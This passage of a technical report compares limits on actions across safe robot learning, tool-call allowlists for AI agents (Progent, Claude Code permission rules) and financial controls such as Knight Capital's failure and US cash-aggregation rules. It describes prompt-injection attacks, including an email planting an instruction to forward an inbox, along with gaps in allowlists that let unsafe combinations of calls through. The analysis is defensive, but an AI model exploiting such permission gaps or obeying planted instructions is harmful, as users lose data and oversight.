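| The same with a penalty | 19.70 | 8,475 | 4,102 |
| TD3, scaling to the edge | 18.46 | 9,165 | 3,377 |
| TD3, radial squashing | 18.76 | 8,736 | 3,467 |
| SAC, correction in the environment with a penalty | 19.45 | 9,973 | 4,127 |

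Earlier papers used the method in the first row as their baseline. Its critic is trained only on corrected actions, but the policy is trained using the critic's scores for uncorrected ones. Some of the earlier advantage of complicated methods may therefore have come from a weak baseline. Treating the correction as part of the environment did about as well as the specialised algorithms.

Putting the solver inside the policy was too slow to test on the larger robots at the usual batch size (the number of examples in each training update). With batches of 16, this method scored at most 7,306 on HalfCheetah, compared with 7,387 for radial squashing, which took much less computing time.

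Adding the power cap had little effect on the arm's reward. SAC with the correction in the environment scored 18.61 with torque limits alone and 18.78 under the tightest power cap, a difference well within the noise. The benchmark did not include a version with smaller separate torque limits, so its results don't show how much reward those limits would have lost.

### Newer results on reward, violations and speed

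Markgraf and colleagues studied where to put the correction, using TD3 on four tasks. The rewards below are negative, so values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, the table shows the best of the settings they tried, so it somewhat overstates how well the remedies work.

| Task | Environment, plain | Environment, penalty | Policy, plain | Policy, best remedy | Time, plain policy version ÷ plain environment version |
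|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 | 6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 | 12.0 |
| Navigation around obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | 3.6 |
| Home battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 | 12.3 |

The plain policy version did worse on the three harder tasks, as expected from the zero-slope argument. With a remedy, it did as well or better but took several times the computing time. Penalties should also be chosen carefully. On the pendulum, the heaviest one lowered the environment version's reward from −11.5 to −45.5, even though the gate had hardly been intervening without it.

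Brahmanage and colleagues measured how often a policy proposes an unsafe action during training. Projection corrects each unsafe proposal before it reaches the robot, but each correction requires a call to the solver. They compared their generator with several methods, including SAC with projection and a penalty, and an earlier generator that had to learn from examples of safe actions.

| Constraint | SAC with projection | Earlier generator | New generator |
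|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, squared torques | 16.5% | 0.03% | 1.7% |
| HalfCheetah, power | 46.7% | 61.1% | 5.0% |
| Walker2d, power and squared torques | 20.4% | 47.8% | 1.6% |
| Arm, ring | 97.0% | 24.8% | 0.01% |
| Hopper, shell | 77.7% | 32.3% | 2.2% |

The first three safe sets are convex, meaning that every action on a straight line between two safe actions is also safe, but the ring and the shell are not convex. On the arm, the sum of the squared torques must lie between 0.04 and 0.05, so the safe actions form a thin ring covering 0.8% of the torque box. Zero torque is unsafe under this rule, and it has no single nearest safe action because every point on the ring's inner edge is equally close to it. Brahmanage and colleagues constructed the rule to make projection difficult, and a real arm is unlikely to have one like it.

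On the two non-convex tasks, the method ran about ten times as fast as the projection methods and at least twice as fast as the earlier generator. On the convex tasks, it ran at a similar speed to both. Its rewards were comparable to theirs on all the tasks. The speed gain is therefore largest where the solver is slow and the policy would otherwise have to call it at almost every step.

### Total cost, peak cost and a cap at every step

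The limits so far apply to each action separately. A constrained Markov decision process, the standard framework for safety over a whole run, instead assigns a cost to each step and limits the expected total cost. The total usually gives less weight to later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, an overload at step 100 counts 37% as much as one at the start.

Let the cost at each step be the number of watts above 40. One run exceeds the limit by 1 W on 20 steps, and another exceeds it by 20 W on the one step where it uses full torque. Both have an undiscounted total cost of 20, but a fuse in the supply that blows at 10 W over the limit would blow only in the second run. The budget also applies to an average over runs, so a policy could have a total cost of 0 in nine runs and 200 in the tenth and still average 20.

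A cap on the peak cost rules out any single large overload. It is equivalent to a cap at every step, since the largest cost stays below a limit exactly when every cost does. The permitted sequences of costs therefore form a box, and a gate that measures the current speeds can enforce the cap without a log. A cap on the total cost needs a running sum, as the refund budget did. The two caps are equivalent when costs cannot be negative and the budget is zero, because an expected total of zero then rules out even one overload.

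Peak limits are harder to train for than limits on expected totals. The usual method multiplies the limited quantity by a weight, subtracts the result from the reward, and raises the weight while the policy is over the limit. For expected totals, this gives the correct optimum if some policy stays strictly under the limit, because policies can be mixed. Suppose a bold policy earns a reward of 10 with an expected total of 40, and a gentle one earns 4 with a total of 0. Tossing a coin before each run to choose between them earns 7 on average with an expected total of 20, which meets a limit of 20. The coin toss doesn't help under a peak limit, because half the runs still reach the bold policy's peak.

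*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves that the price method can fail for peak costs, even in a problem with only two states. The paper's alternative trains the policy to reduce whichever is larger, the amount by which the peak exceeds its cap or the shortfall in reward divided by a large constant. To guarantee a violation of at most 0.01 with a discount factor of 0.99, the constant must be at least 10,000, so reward has almost no influence until the policy is very close to meeting the cap.

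### A safe action must leave another safe action

A robot that obeys a cap at every step can still reach a state from which no action is safe. For example, a cart rolling towards a wall might brake at 2 m/s² at most. At a speed of v m/s it needs v²/4 metres to stop, so at 2 m/s it needs 1 m. If it is 0.9 m from the wall at that speed, it has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a collision.

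The gate should therefore keep the cart in states where its distance to the wall is at least v²/4. These states form a control invariant set, meaning that from each of them at least one action keeps the cart in the set. Suppose the cart is 1.2 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, and the gate decides every 0.1 seconds.

1. If the cart coasts, it will be 1.0 m away at 2 m/s. It needs 1.0 m to stop, so the gate allows this, though the cart must then brake fully.
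2. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it will be 0.99 m away at 2.2 m/s. It needs 1.21 m to stop, so the gate blocks this.

The condition depends on distance and speed together, so the swap argument also applies to states. Being 1 m away at 2 m/s is safe, and so is being 4 m away at 4 m/s, but being 1 m away at 4 m/s is not. Any separate minimum distance and maximum speed that allow both safe states also allow the unsafe one. The gate needs no log of earlier actions, because the distance and speed it measures already reflect the effects of those actions.

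Krasowski and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a provably safe action. Every state that the action could lead to must be safe and must have a provably safe action available. By induction, a robot that starts in such a state can remain safe until the end of the run. A gate can check the condition against an invariant set computed in advance, or it can predict all reachable states some way ahead and require that they end in a region already known to be safe, such as standing still.

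One formula describes the cart's invariant set, but most robots have no such formula. One rigorous method divides the possible states into a grid, and Kochdumper and colleagues point out that the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points for each variable, a pendulum's angle and speed give a grid of 10,000 points. A quadrotor moving in a vertical plane has six variables, so its grid has a trillion points.

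Walter and colleagues use simpler shapes called zonotopes, which are sums of line segments. A box is a zonotope whose segments are at right angles, and tilted segments let the shape follow a constraint on several variables at once. The gate must check that the zonotope of possible next states fits inside the safe zonotope. This check is coNP-complete, so they use a faster test that sometimes rejects a set that fits but never accepts one that doesn't. Zonotopes are symmetric about their centre, which can exclude safe actions when the true safe set is lopsided.

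Even with these shortcuts, training on the pendulum took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long with projection as without a gate, and 7.5 to 9.9 times as long with the ray mask. General-purpose software may cause much of this slowdown, and Walter and colleagues expect a custom solver to be faster.

Obstacles add another difficulty because they usually make the set of safe actions non-convex. A robot avoids a flat-sided obstacle if it stays on the outer side of at least one face, and a solver has to choose which one. Kochdumper and colleagues compute how the reachable states depend on the action, use this to derive the constraints, and have the solver choose the face and the action together. This is mixed-integer optimisation, which is generally much harder than a quadratic program.

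All these guarantees depend on a model that covers everything the real robot might do. Brahmanage and colleagues also tested their method on tasks without such a model, including two in which a spaceship had to avoid walls. They used random trial runs to estimate how each action would change the distance to danger, and required the next state to be safe. Their method still broke the constraint in about 12% of episodes in one task and 11% in the other, compared with 14% to 92% for the other methods. Some of the failures presumably came from errors in the estimate. But the check also covered only the next step, so an action could pass it and still leave the ship with no safe move.

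## Rules on the arguments of tool calls: Progent and coding-agent allowlists

A gate on tool calls can read the tool name and all the arguments of a call before the call runs, without a model of the physical world. Developers often use such a gate to enforce an allowlist, a list of the calls an agent may make. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an allowlist system built to stop prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent reads.

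A Progent rule names one tool, states whether it allows or forbids the call, and lists conditions on the arguments. For the purchasing agent, a rule could allow `place_order` when the quantity is at most 100 and the price is at most $500. A call has to meet every condition, so the allowed combinations of quantity and price form a box.

A policy can contain several allow rules for the same tool, and a call needs to match only one of them, so the set of accepted calls is a union of boxes. This makes it easy to loosen a policy by accident. If the administrator splits the example into one allow rule for quantity and another for price, an order for 1,000 units at $500 doesn't match the quantity rule but does match the price rule, so Progent allows it.

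Forbid rules remove boxes from the set of accepted calls. Suppose the administrator keeps the original allow rule and forbids orders with both a quantity above 10 and a price above $50. Every remaining order has either at most 10 units at up to $500 each or at most 100 units at up to $50 each, so none costs more than $5,000. Progent then accepts both $5,000 orders from the first example and blocks the $50,000 order, but it also blocks an order for 20 chairs at $100 each, which would cost only $2,000.

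### Why a rule cannot multiply quantity by price

Progent's grammar lets a condition compare an argument with a constant, check whether it is in a list, match it against a text pattern, or test the length or elements of a list. A condition can combine these tests with "and", "or" and "not". However, each condition covers a single argument, and the grammar has no arithmetic. A rule therefore can't multiply quantity by price, and it can't limit a refund to the original charge when both are arguments of the call.

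Shi and colleagues implement the rules in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing what JSON data may contain. They chose it because model providers already use JSON for tool calls and language models can write it without extra training. They describe no additional operation for relating two arguments.

An administrator can still match the $5,000 limit exactly, because quantities are whole numbers. This takes 91 allow rules: up to 10 units at up to $500 each, up to 11 at up to $454.54, and so on, ending with up to 100 units at up to $50. No shorter list works, because a rule that allowed two of those quantities, each at its highest safe price, would also allow the larger quantity at the higher price, which costs more than $5,000.

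Changing the tool is simpler. If `place_order` also takes the total as an argument, one Progent rule can limit the total to $5,000. But the agent supplies all three numbers, so the tool's own code, instead of the gate, has to do the joint check that the total equals quantity × price.

### How Progent decides

For each call, Progent takes these steps:

1. It selects the rules for the tool in the call.
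2. It puts the forbid rules before the allow rules.
3. It goes through them in that order, and the first rule whose conditions all hold decides the outcome.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

By default, the agent then receives an error message that gives the reason and can try something else. A developer can instead have Progent stop the run or ask the user.

In Progent, an organisation can set fixed rules that take priority over the rules for a particular task. Progent applies the task's rules only when the organisation's rules neither allow nor forbid the call. A task rule therefore can't allow a call that the organisation forbids. But it can allow a call that the organisation's rules don't cover, so the combined policy can allow more than the organisation's rules alone, contrary to what Shi and colleagues state.

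The order of the rules matters when different departments set different limits. If purchasing's rule comes first and allows purchases of up to 100 units, that decision is final, and finance's price limit never applies to those purchases. For both limits to hold, the departments have to write them as forbid rules.

### Rewriting the policy after each step

Progent's policy can change during a task because the agent may not learn what the task requires until it has started work, as with the refund to last week's sender. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks the agent to do whatever an email titled "TODOs for the week" requests. The first policy allows only a search for that email.

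| Step | Agent's call | Result | Change to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the email | It requests a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | Allow reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages |
| 2 | Look up Slack details | The user's handle is `alice` | Allow Slack messages only to `alice` |
| 3 | Read the 20 latest emails | One contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider | None |
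| 4 | Email the inbox to the outsider | Progent blocks it, because no rule allows `send_email` | None |
| 5 | Send the summary to `alice` on Slack | Progent allows it | None |

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request. After each call, the model decides, without seeing the call's result, whether the policy might need to change. It reads the result, which may contain an attacker's text, only if a change might be needed, and then proposes a new policy.

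A solver, a program for settling logical questions, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one would not. If there is no such call, the change is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. Swapping one permitted recipient for another counts as an expansion, even though the list stays the same length. If the planted instruction at step 3 had led the model to propose a rule for `send_email`, the solver would have flagged the rule and an approver could have refused it.

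Progent therefore has a kind of memory, because the current policy can depend on earlier results, as the limit on the Slack recipient does.

Updating the policy does not give the gate a running total. Suppose the purchasing agent has $5,000 to spend in a week and places an order for $3,000. The language model could then lower the limit on the next order to $2,000, and the solver would accept this as a narrowing. But Shi and colleagues also count an unchanged policy as a narrowing, so the solver would accept no change too. Their guarantee that permissions never grow without approval would hold even if the agent placed ten orders of $5,000 each. The model might also skip the update entirely, because its first check is supposed to pass over calls that bring in no useful information, such as sending an email, and it could treat placing an order the same way.

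### What Progent achieved on two benchmarks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the better-known of the two benchmarks that Shi and colleagues used. It simulates office work, Slack, travel booking and banking. The original version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and it pairs every task with every goal in the same environment, which gives 629 test cases. Code checks the final state of the environment to see whether the user's task and the attack succeeded. The other benchmark, *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), covers ten kinds of agent, and Shi and colleagues used its five templates for planted instructions.

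In Progent's tests, the agent ran on GPT-4o, and the same model wrote the policies. Every policy expansion was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. With Progent, 1.0% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 39.9% without it. On ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many of the users' tasks as it did without Progent.

The AgentDojo results also show how much the policy updates contributed.

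| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from the first policy, which the model wrote before reading any untrusted text. Only 6% of updates were expansions that needed approval, so a careful user would have few to review.

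*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested defences against attacks that adapt to them. Attack success against Progent stayed low, but the agent's task completion rate without an attack fell by up to 7 percentage points.

### How many of the attacks use only permitted calls

These are good results against prompt injection, but they are little evidence about unsafe combinations. Testing for those requires an attack made up of calls that the task permits.

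Debenedetti and colleagues report that in 17% of AgentDojo's cases, or about 107 of the original 629, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack. In the other 83%, an allowlist naming only the tools the task needs is enough to stop the attack. In these cases, the task typically only reads data, while the attack has to send or change something.

Even 17% overestimates the share of attacks that use only permitted calls, because the figure is based only on which tools are called, not on their arguments. Paying a bill and sending money to a thief both require the transfer tool, but a rule on the recipient can allow the first and block the second. Debenedetti and colleagues did not count how many attacks would still be permitted if arguments were restricted too.

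Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks. They write that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the least privilege needed for the task, such as one that persuades an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid options. They also removed two attacker goals of this kind from AgentDojo's travel environment. Each was paired with 20 user tasks, so this removed 40 of the original 629 cases. They reason that someone who controls a hotel listing can change the information in it, which would mislead a person as well. That's a fair objection to those two goals, but removing them means the 1.0% leaves out the cases most relevant to combinations.

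Limiting which tools an agent can use can block most attacks, even without rules on the tools' arguments. AgentDojo includes a much simpler defence than Progent, a tool filter, in which a model reads the user's request and chooses the necessary tools before the agent starts. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates the filter's results from published logs for 76 tasks. Attack success was 45.7% without a defence and 6.5% with the filter, and the agent completed slightly more tasks with the filter. Ma and colleagues also attribute Progent's success to limits on tools in tasks where the user leaves the choice of action to an outside document. For many of these tasks, Progent's policy contains only tools that read data, so an attack that has to change something fails however the attacker words it.

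Argument rules matter more when the task and the attack use the same tool. *NOMOS* (2026) reports an experiment on one AgentDojo environment, apparently banking, judging by the case counts. The tool filter left attack success at 11.8% and cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 79.2% to 58.3%. A gate that checked each call stopped every attack and reduced that share by only 8.3 percentage points. This is good evidence for checking arguments, but not for checking them jointly.

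ASB can't provide evidence on either question. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, point out that its tools take no arguments and that any call to an attacker's tool counts as a successful attack. The benchmark also forces that tool into the agent's toolset, and attack success fell from 70% to 9.25% when it stopped doing so. Progent's improvement on ASB therefore comes from tool names alone. Shi and colleagues found that most of the remaining failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions close to those of legitimate ones.

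*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent on violations spread over several calls, such as using a file before validating it. Of the 152 recorded runs, 72 broke a rule and 80 did not.

| | Violating runs detected | Acceptable runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 40 of 72 (56%) | 47 of 80 (59%) |
| VIGIL, which checks the whole history | 69 of 72 (96%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Progent flagged a larger share of the acceptable runs than of the violating ones, so it was no better than guessing on this test. On AgentDojo, under the same scoring, it detected 95.0% of violations. Li and colleagues say it did better there because most violations in AgentDojo are visible in a single action.

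The test set favours VIGIL, since VIGIL's developers built it around the kind of violation that their system targets. Progent's false alarms had a different cause from its misses. The written rules rarely listed every safe command or file, so an allowlist made from them blocked harmless calls. A gate that recorded every earlier call would also block harmless calls if it allowed only what was on the list.

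VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per run. A language model spent 4.05 seconds of that translating the written rules into formal ones, and the solver took 0.27 seconds. An operator could run the translation once and store the result. VIGIL checks only tool calls, so it can miss a violation that happens inside a script.

### Claude Code's permission rules

Coding agents need an allowlist for much less orderly actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs shell commands, which are lines of text that can start almost any program on the computer. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes three kinds of rule. A deny rule blocks a call, an ask rule makes Claude Code request the user's permission, and an allow rule lets the call proceed without a question. Claude Code checks them in that order, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. In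 manual mode, it also asks about any shell command that no rule covers, except for a built-in set of read-only commands.

A rule for shell commands is a text pattern. `Bash(git log *)` covers every command that begins with `git log`. The star stands for any text, including spaces, so it can cover several arguments. A pattern can specify the exact wording of a command, but it can't add or multiply the numbers in that command.

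For most other arguments, Claude Code has deny and ask rules that each name a single parameter. For example, the tool that starts a helper agent has one parameter for the model and another for isolation. A developer may want to block one model only when it runs with a particular isolation setting. Two deny rules would block every call that has either value, so the remaining calls form a box. A Progent forbid rule can combine the two conditions and block only the unwanted combination. Claude Code does not accept single-parameter allow rules because one acceptable parameter doesn't establish that the whole call is safe. This reason, given by Anthropic, is essentially the problem with separate limits.

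A single shell line can contain several commands, so Claude Code splits it at the symbols that join them. It runs the line without asking the user only if every part is acceptable, but a deny or ask rule applies if any part matches it. This stops an unapproved command from running just because it follows an approved one. If Claude Code cannot parse a line, it asks the user.

The split also means that the allow rules apply to each part separately. Suppose a developer wants the agent to run the tests before it saves a change with `git commit`. Allow rules for `npm test` and `git commit` permit that order, but they also permit the commit without the tests.

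The same thing happens when a user approves a combined command and chooses not to be asked again. Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval. For example, after a user approves `git status && npm test`, it saves a rule for `npm test`, which then applies regardless of what comes before it, even though the user approved only the combination.

Anthropic has added checks to Claude Code for a few combinations of commands that it knows to be risky. For example, Claude Code asks the user before running a line that moves to a different directory and then uses `git`. Changing directory and running a read-only `git` command are each normally harmless, but the new directory can contain scripts that `git` runs automatically.

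Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain the arguments of a shell command "fragile", because there are many ways to write the same request and the pattern matches only the text. It also warns that a deny rule covers the usual way of running a program and is not a security boundary around that program. For a restriction that has to hold however the agent words the command, it recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses that shell commands can reach. But the sandbox limits files and addresses separately, so it can't enforce a rule that the agent may contact a certain address only if it has not read a certain file.

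A developer can enforce joint conditions with a hook, a program that Claude Code runs before a tool call. The hook can inspect the full call and block it, even if an allow rule permits it. If the purchasing agent ran in Claude Code, a hook of a few lines could multiply quantity by price and enforce the $5,000 limit exactly. The developer would have to write and maintain that code, and a weekly limit would also need a record of earlier orders kept across sessions.

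## Trading and cash-reporting rules: from single transactions to totals

US regulators required banks and brokers to keep running totals well before AI agents could spend money. On 1 August 2012, the stockbroker Knight Capital had no total that could stop its orders, and it lost more than $460 million on 45 minutes of trades. US banks add up their customers' cash transactions, and official reviews show roughly what that costs.

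### The fault in Knight's order router

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Part of that went through SMARS, a router that received a parent order and sent one or more smaller child orders to the exchanges to fill it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how the router failed. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

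1. The router once had a feature called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped the child orders when the parent was complete.
2. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
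4. On 1 August, orders with that flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without a working counter, it went on sending child orders for parents that were already complete.
5. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the other seven servers, which started Power Peg there too.

Suppose a parent order is for 1,000 shares and the router sends child orders of 100. The first ten complete it, and the eleventh is a mistake, though it may look exactly like the tenth. A limit on the size of each child order can't distinguish the two. The counter could, because it applied one limit to all of a parent's child orders together.

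The router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for a total of more than 397 million shares. The average trade was about 100 shares, a size that would not have looked odd. Knight ended up with a net $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks, and in the other 74 it had sold a net $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

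### The checks Knight had and the total it lacked

Most of Knight's checks for erroneous orders ran before orders reached the router, so they could not catch an error inside it. Another rule kept an order's limit price within 9.5% of the best price in the market. It did not apply to the 212 orders, because they arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. It would have been a poor defence anyway, because the problem was the number of orders rather than their prices. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

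Its aggregate checks could not stop an order either.

| Aggregate check | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Position limits for some trading groups | They left out orders that Knight had sent but exchanges had not yet filled |
| A $2 million limit on the "33 Account", which held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a parent order | Knight had not connected it to any automated control on the firm's total exposure |
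| PMON, a screen showing positions after each trade | It had no alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy |
| A capital limit for the whole firm | Knight had none that would automatically block orders |

Knight built up $6.65 billion in positions in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second. If they all passed through the 33 Account at an even rate, the account exceeded its limit within the first second. Senior staff noticed the account growing when the market opened, but could not quickly work out why because it mixed positions from several sources.

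The software fault caused the unwanted orders, which continued because Knight had no firm-wide limit on the total. A second person checking the installation could have prevented the whole episode, as could anyone who acted on the 97 automatic emails about Power Peg that staff received before the market opened. A firm-wide limit would have let the first wrong orders through but stopped the rest, whatever had caused them. This matters because software faults vary. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. Knight responded with fixes for that one system, which did not protect it from the faulty router.

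A firm-wide limit also has to apply to the right total. If Knight had subtracted the value of the shares it owed from the value of the shares it held, the result would have been $350 million, about 5% of the gross figure. The total also depends on when the firm counts an order. Suppose a firm has a $2 million limit, holds $1.9 million of shares, and sends ten orders for $100,000 each before any of them is filled. A gate that counts only completed trades lets all ten through, and the firm ends up with $2.9 million. A gate that counts orders as it sends them allows one, but it must subtract any order that expires, or it will block later orders that are within the limit. The designer of a spending cap for an AI agent must likewise decide whether to count payments in progress.

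### What the market access rule requires

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, covers brokers who trade directly on an exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) extends it to brokers who lend that access to their customers. The rule requires controls reasonably designed to block two groups of orders before they reach the market:

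- **Erroneous orders.** These are orders outside suitable limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates.
- **Orders that break an aggregate limit.** The broker must set credit or capital thresholds in advance, for each customer and for itself, and block orders that would exceed them.

Even the first requirement needs a gate that keeps a record of earlier orders, because a single order isn't enough to identify a duplicate or a burst. The SEC found that Knight had met neither requirement. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, and the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

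Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls when the rule came into force and concluded that they satisfied it. The department mostly listed the controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or whether PMON could block an order.

### Three cash deposits

US law also sets a threshold for total cash, but exceeding it only triggers a report, and the bank still accepts the money. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes the rule's history. The Treasury set the reporting threshold at $10,000 in 1972. In 1987, the Treasury required banks to add transactions together because people were splitting their cash to stay below the threshold.

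Under the current rule, the eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Cash paid in and cash taken out are totaled separately. All of a bank's branches count as one bank, and weekend deposits count as received on the next business day. The transactions can involve different accounts. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the reporting system, gives an example in *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation*. A person pays $5,000 into a personal account and $6,000 into an employer's account on the same day, for a total of $11,000.

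Now suppose a café owner makes three cash deposits of $4,000, for a total of $12,000, and each bank knows who is depositing.

| Where and when | Largest daily total at any one bank | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Three branches of one bank on Monday | $12,000 | Yes |
| One bank on Saturday, Sunday and Monday | $12,000 | Yes |
| One bank on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday | $4,000 | No |
| Three different banks on Monday | $4,000 | No |

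All four patterns are legal if the owner is simply banking the café's takings. But if the owner sold a van for $12,000 in cash and split the money to avoid a report, the deposits are a crime called structuring. The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum of five years in prison, or ten if the person also breaks another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, quotes the definition of structuring in its manual for examiners. The definition covers cash "in any amount" at one or more banks on one or more days. The full wording, in QuickCEN's *31 CFR 1010.100(xx) General Definitions*, adds that the total need not exceed $10,000 at any single bank on any single day.

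The separate offence, which depends on the person's purpose rather than a total, is necessary because a daily threshold is still a separate limit, applied to each day instead of each deposit. Someone could deposit exactly $10,000 on each of 250 business days, $2.5 million in all, without triggering a currency report. Adding up deposits over a week or a month would narrow that gap, but it would also require reports on many more shops that bank modest takings every day.

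A bank can't determine a customer's purpose from amounts and dates alone. The takings and the van money can produce the same three deposits, so their totals would match over any period. Banks have to use whatever else they know and file a suspicious activity report when they suspect structuring. They don't need a separate system to total transactions over more than one business day. OTS, the former regulator of savings banks, stated this in a bulletin that is no longer in force.

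### What it costs to keep the totals

A bank can add up one person's cash transactions only if it knows which ones belong to that person, and the person at the counter may not be a customer. GAO interviewed 13 banks and credit unions, whose practices differed. Some recorded who made every cash transaction. One large bank did so for transactions of $500 or more and said it often collected details it never needed. Three other large banks interpreted the rules differently and did not collect these details for transactions below $10,000.

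FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation* concerns a customer who handed cash to two agents of the same money-transfer company on one day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company's head office knew about both. Another FinCEN ruling with the same title deals with several companies that have one owner. FinCEN decided that a bank does not have to add their cash together just because they share an owner, and that the decision depends on all the circumstances. AI providers have a similar difficulty when one person spreads requests over several accounts.

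Linking too many transactions is also unhelpful. One large bank told GAO about reports with more than 750 parties. Some investigators said large combined reports can mix unrelated transactions, which makes the money harder to trace.

Casino representatives told GAO that reviewing and adding up one day's reports usually takes 7 to 12 hours, and up to two days in busy periods. That delay is tolerable for a report, but it would have made the total useless at Knight.

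Banks and other businesses filed 20.9 million currency reports in the 2023 fiscal year, up from 12.9 million in 2002. FinCEN's estimates imply a cost of about $3.40 per report, or $71 million for the year. Three of the banks and credit unions thought FinCEN's estimates were reasonable, while others estimated their costs at $10 to $81 per report. Even at $10 per report, the total would be $209 million. These figures include reports on single transactions above $10,000, so aggregation accounts for only part of the cost.

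Most of the people and businesses in the reports have probably done nothing wrong. Homeland Security officials told GAO that the reports largely reflect lawful activity, and the industries filers named most often were food shops, restaurants and petrol stations. Banks can exempt some business customers, but the simplest exemption for businesses is generally limited to companies listed on the main stock exchanges. About 6,000 companies are listed there, while the reports for 2023 named nearly 11 million business customers.

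Bank staff told GAO that customers who are uncomfortable giving the personal details the report requires sometimes cancel a large transaction or break it into smaller ones. Breaking it up can count as structuring, and the bank then has to file a suspicious activity report. Banks and other businesses reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. The count doesn't distinguish money launderers from people who just wanted to avoid the form.

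### Are the reports worth it?

Critics point out that investigators never open most of the reports. Of the 167 million filed from 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies opened 5.4% through FinCEN's portal. That figure somewhat understates their use, because investigators can read parts of a report on the search screen without opening it, and some agencies search copies on their own systems. But GAO counted reports opened through either the portal or those systems in 2023, and found that agencies opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports that year.

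Law enforcement agencies defend the reports. GAO estimated from a survey that 91% of agencies with direct access considered them important to investigations or prosecutions, and that 76% thought a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime. Officials also argued that criminals know about the threshold and change their behaviour to avoid it, which exposes them in other ways. If so, the rule can be useful even when nobody files a currency report. But an estimated 64% of agencies could have worked about as efficiently from suspicious activity reports. These figures reflect the agencies' own judgements, and few agencies track results. The tax authority's criminal investigators do, and they traced about 35 new cases a year to currency reports.

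The argument is mainly about the $10,000 threshold, which has never risen with inflation and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had. Raising it to $20,000 would have removed 65% of that year's reports. But it would also have removed many that investigators use, since more than half of the reports they opened in 2023 were for $20,000 or less. This evidence gives little reason to stop adding transactions together. Otherwise, a customer could avoid any threshold by making two smaller deposits at the same counter, and only suspicious activity reports could reveal it.

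The American Bankers Association wants a threshold of at least $30,000 and simpler aggregation rules. GAO also recommended simplifying those rules and reducing the number of unused reports. FinCEN agreed, but GAO still listed all four of its recommendations as open in mid-2026. In July, members of Congress from both parties pressed FinCEN's director to raise the threshold (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that the Treasury is considering higher thresholds that take into account how long a bank has known the customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). Reporting would then depend on both the day's cash and the length of the relationship.

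## Session policies in Amazon's agent platform: adding memory to a memoryless gate

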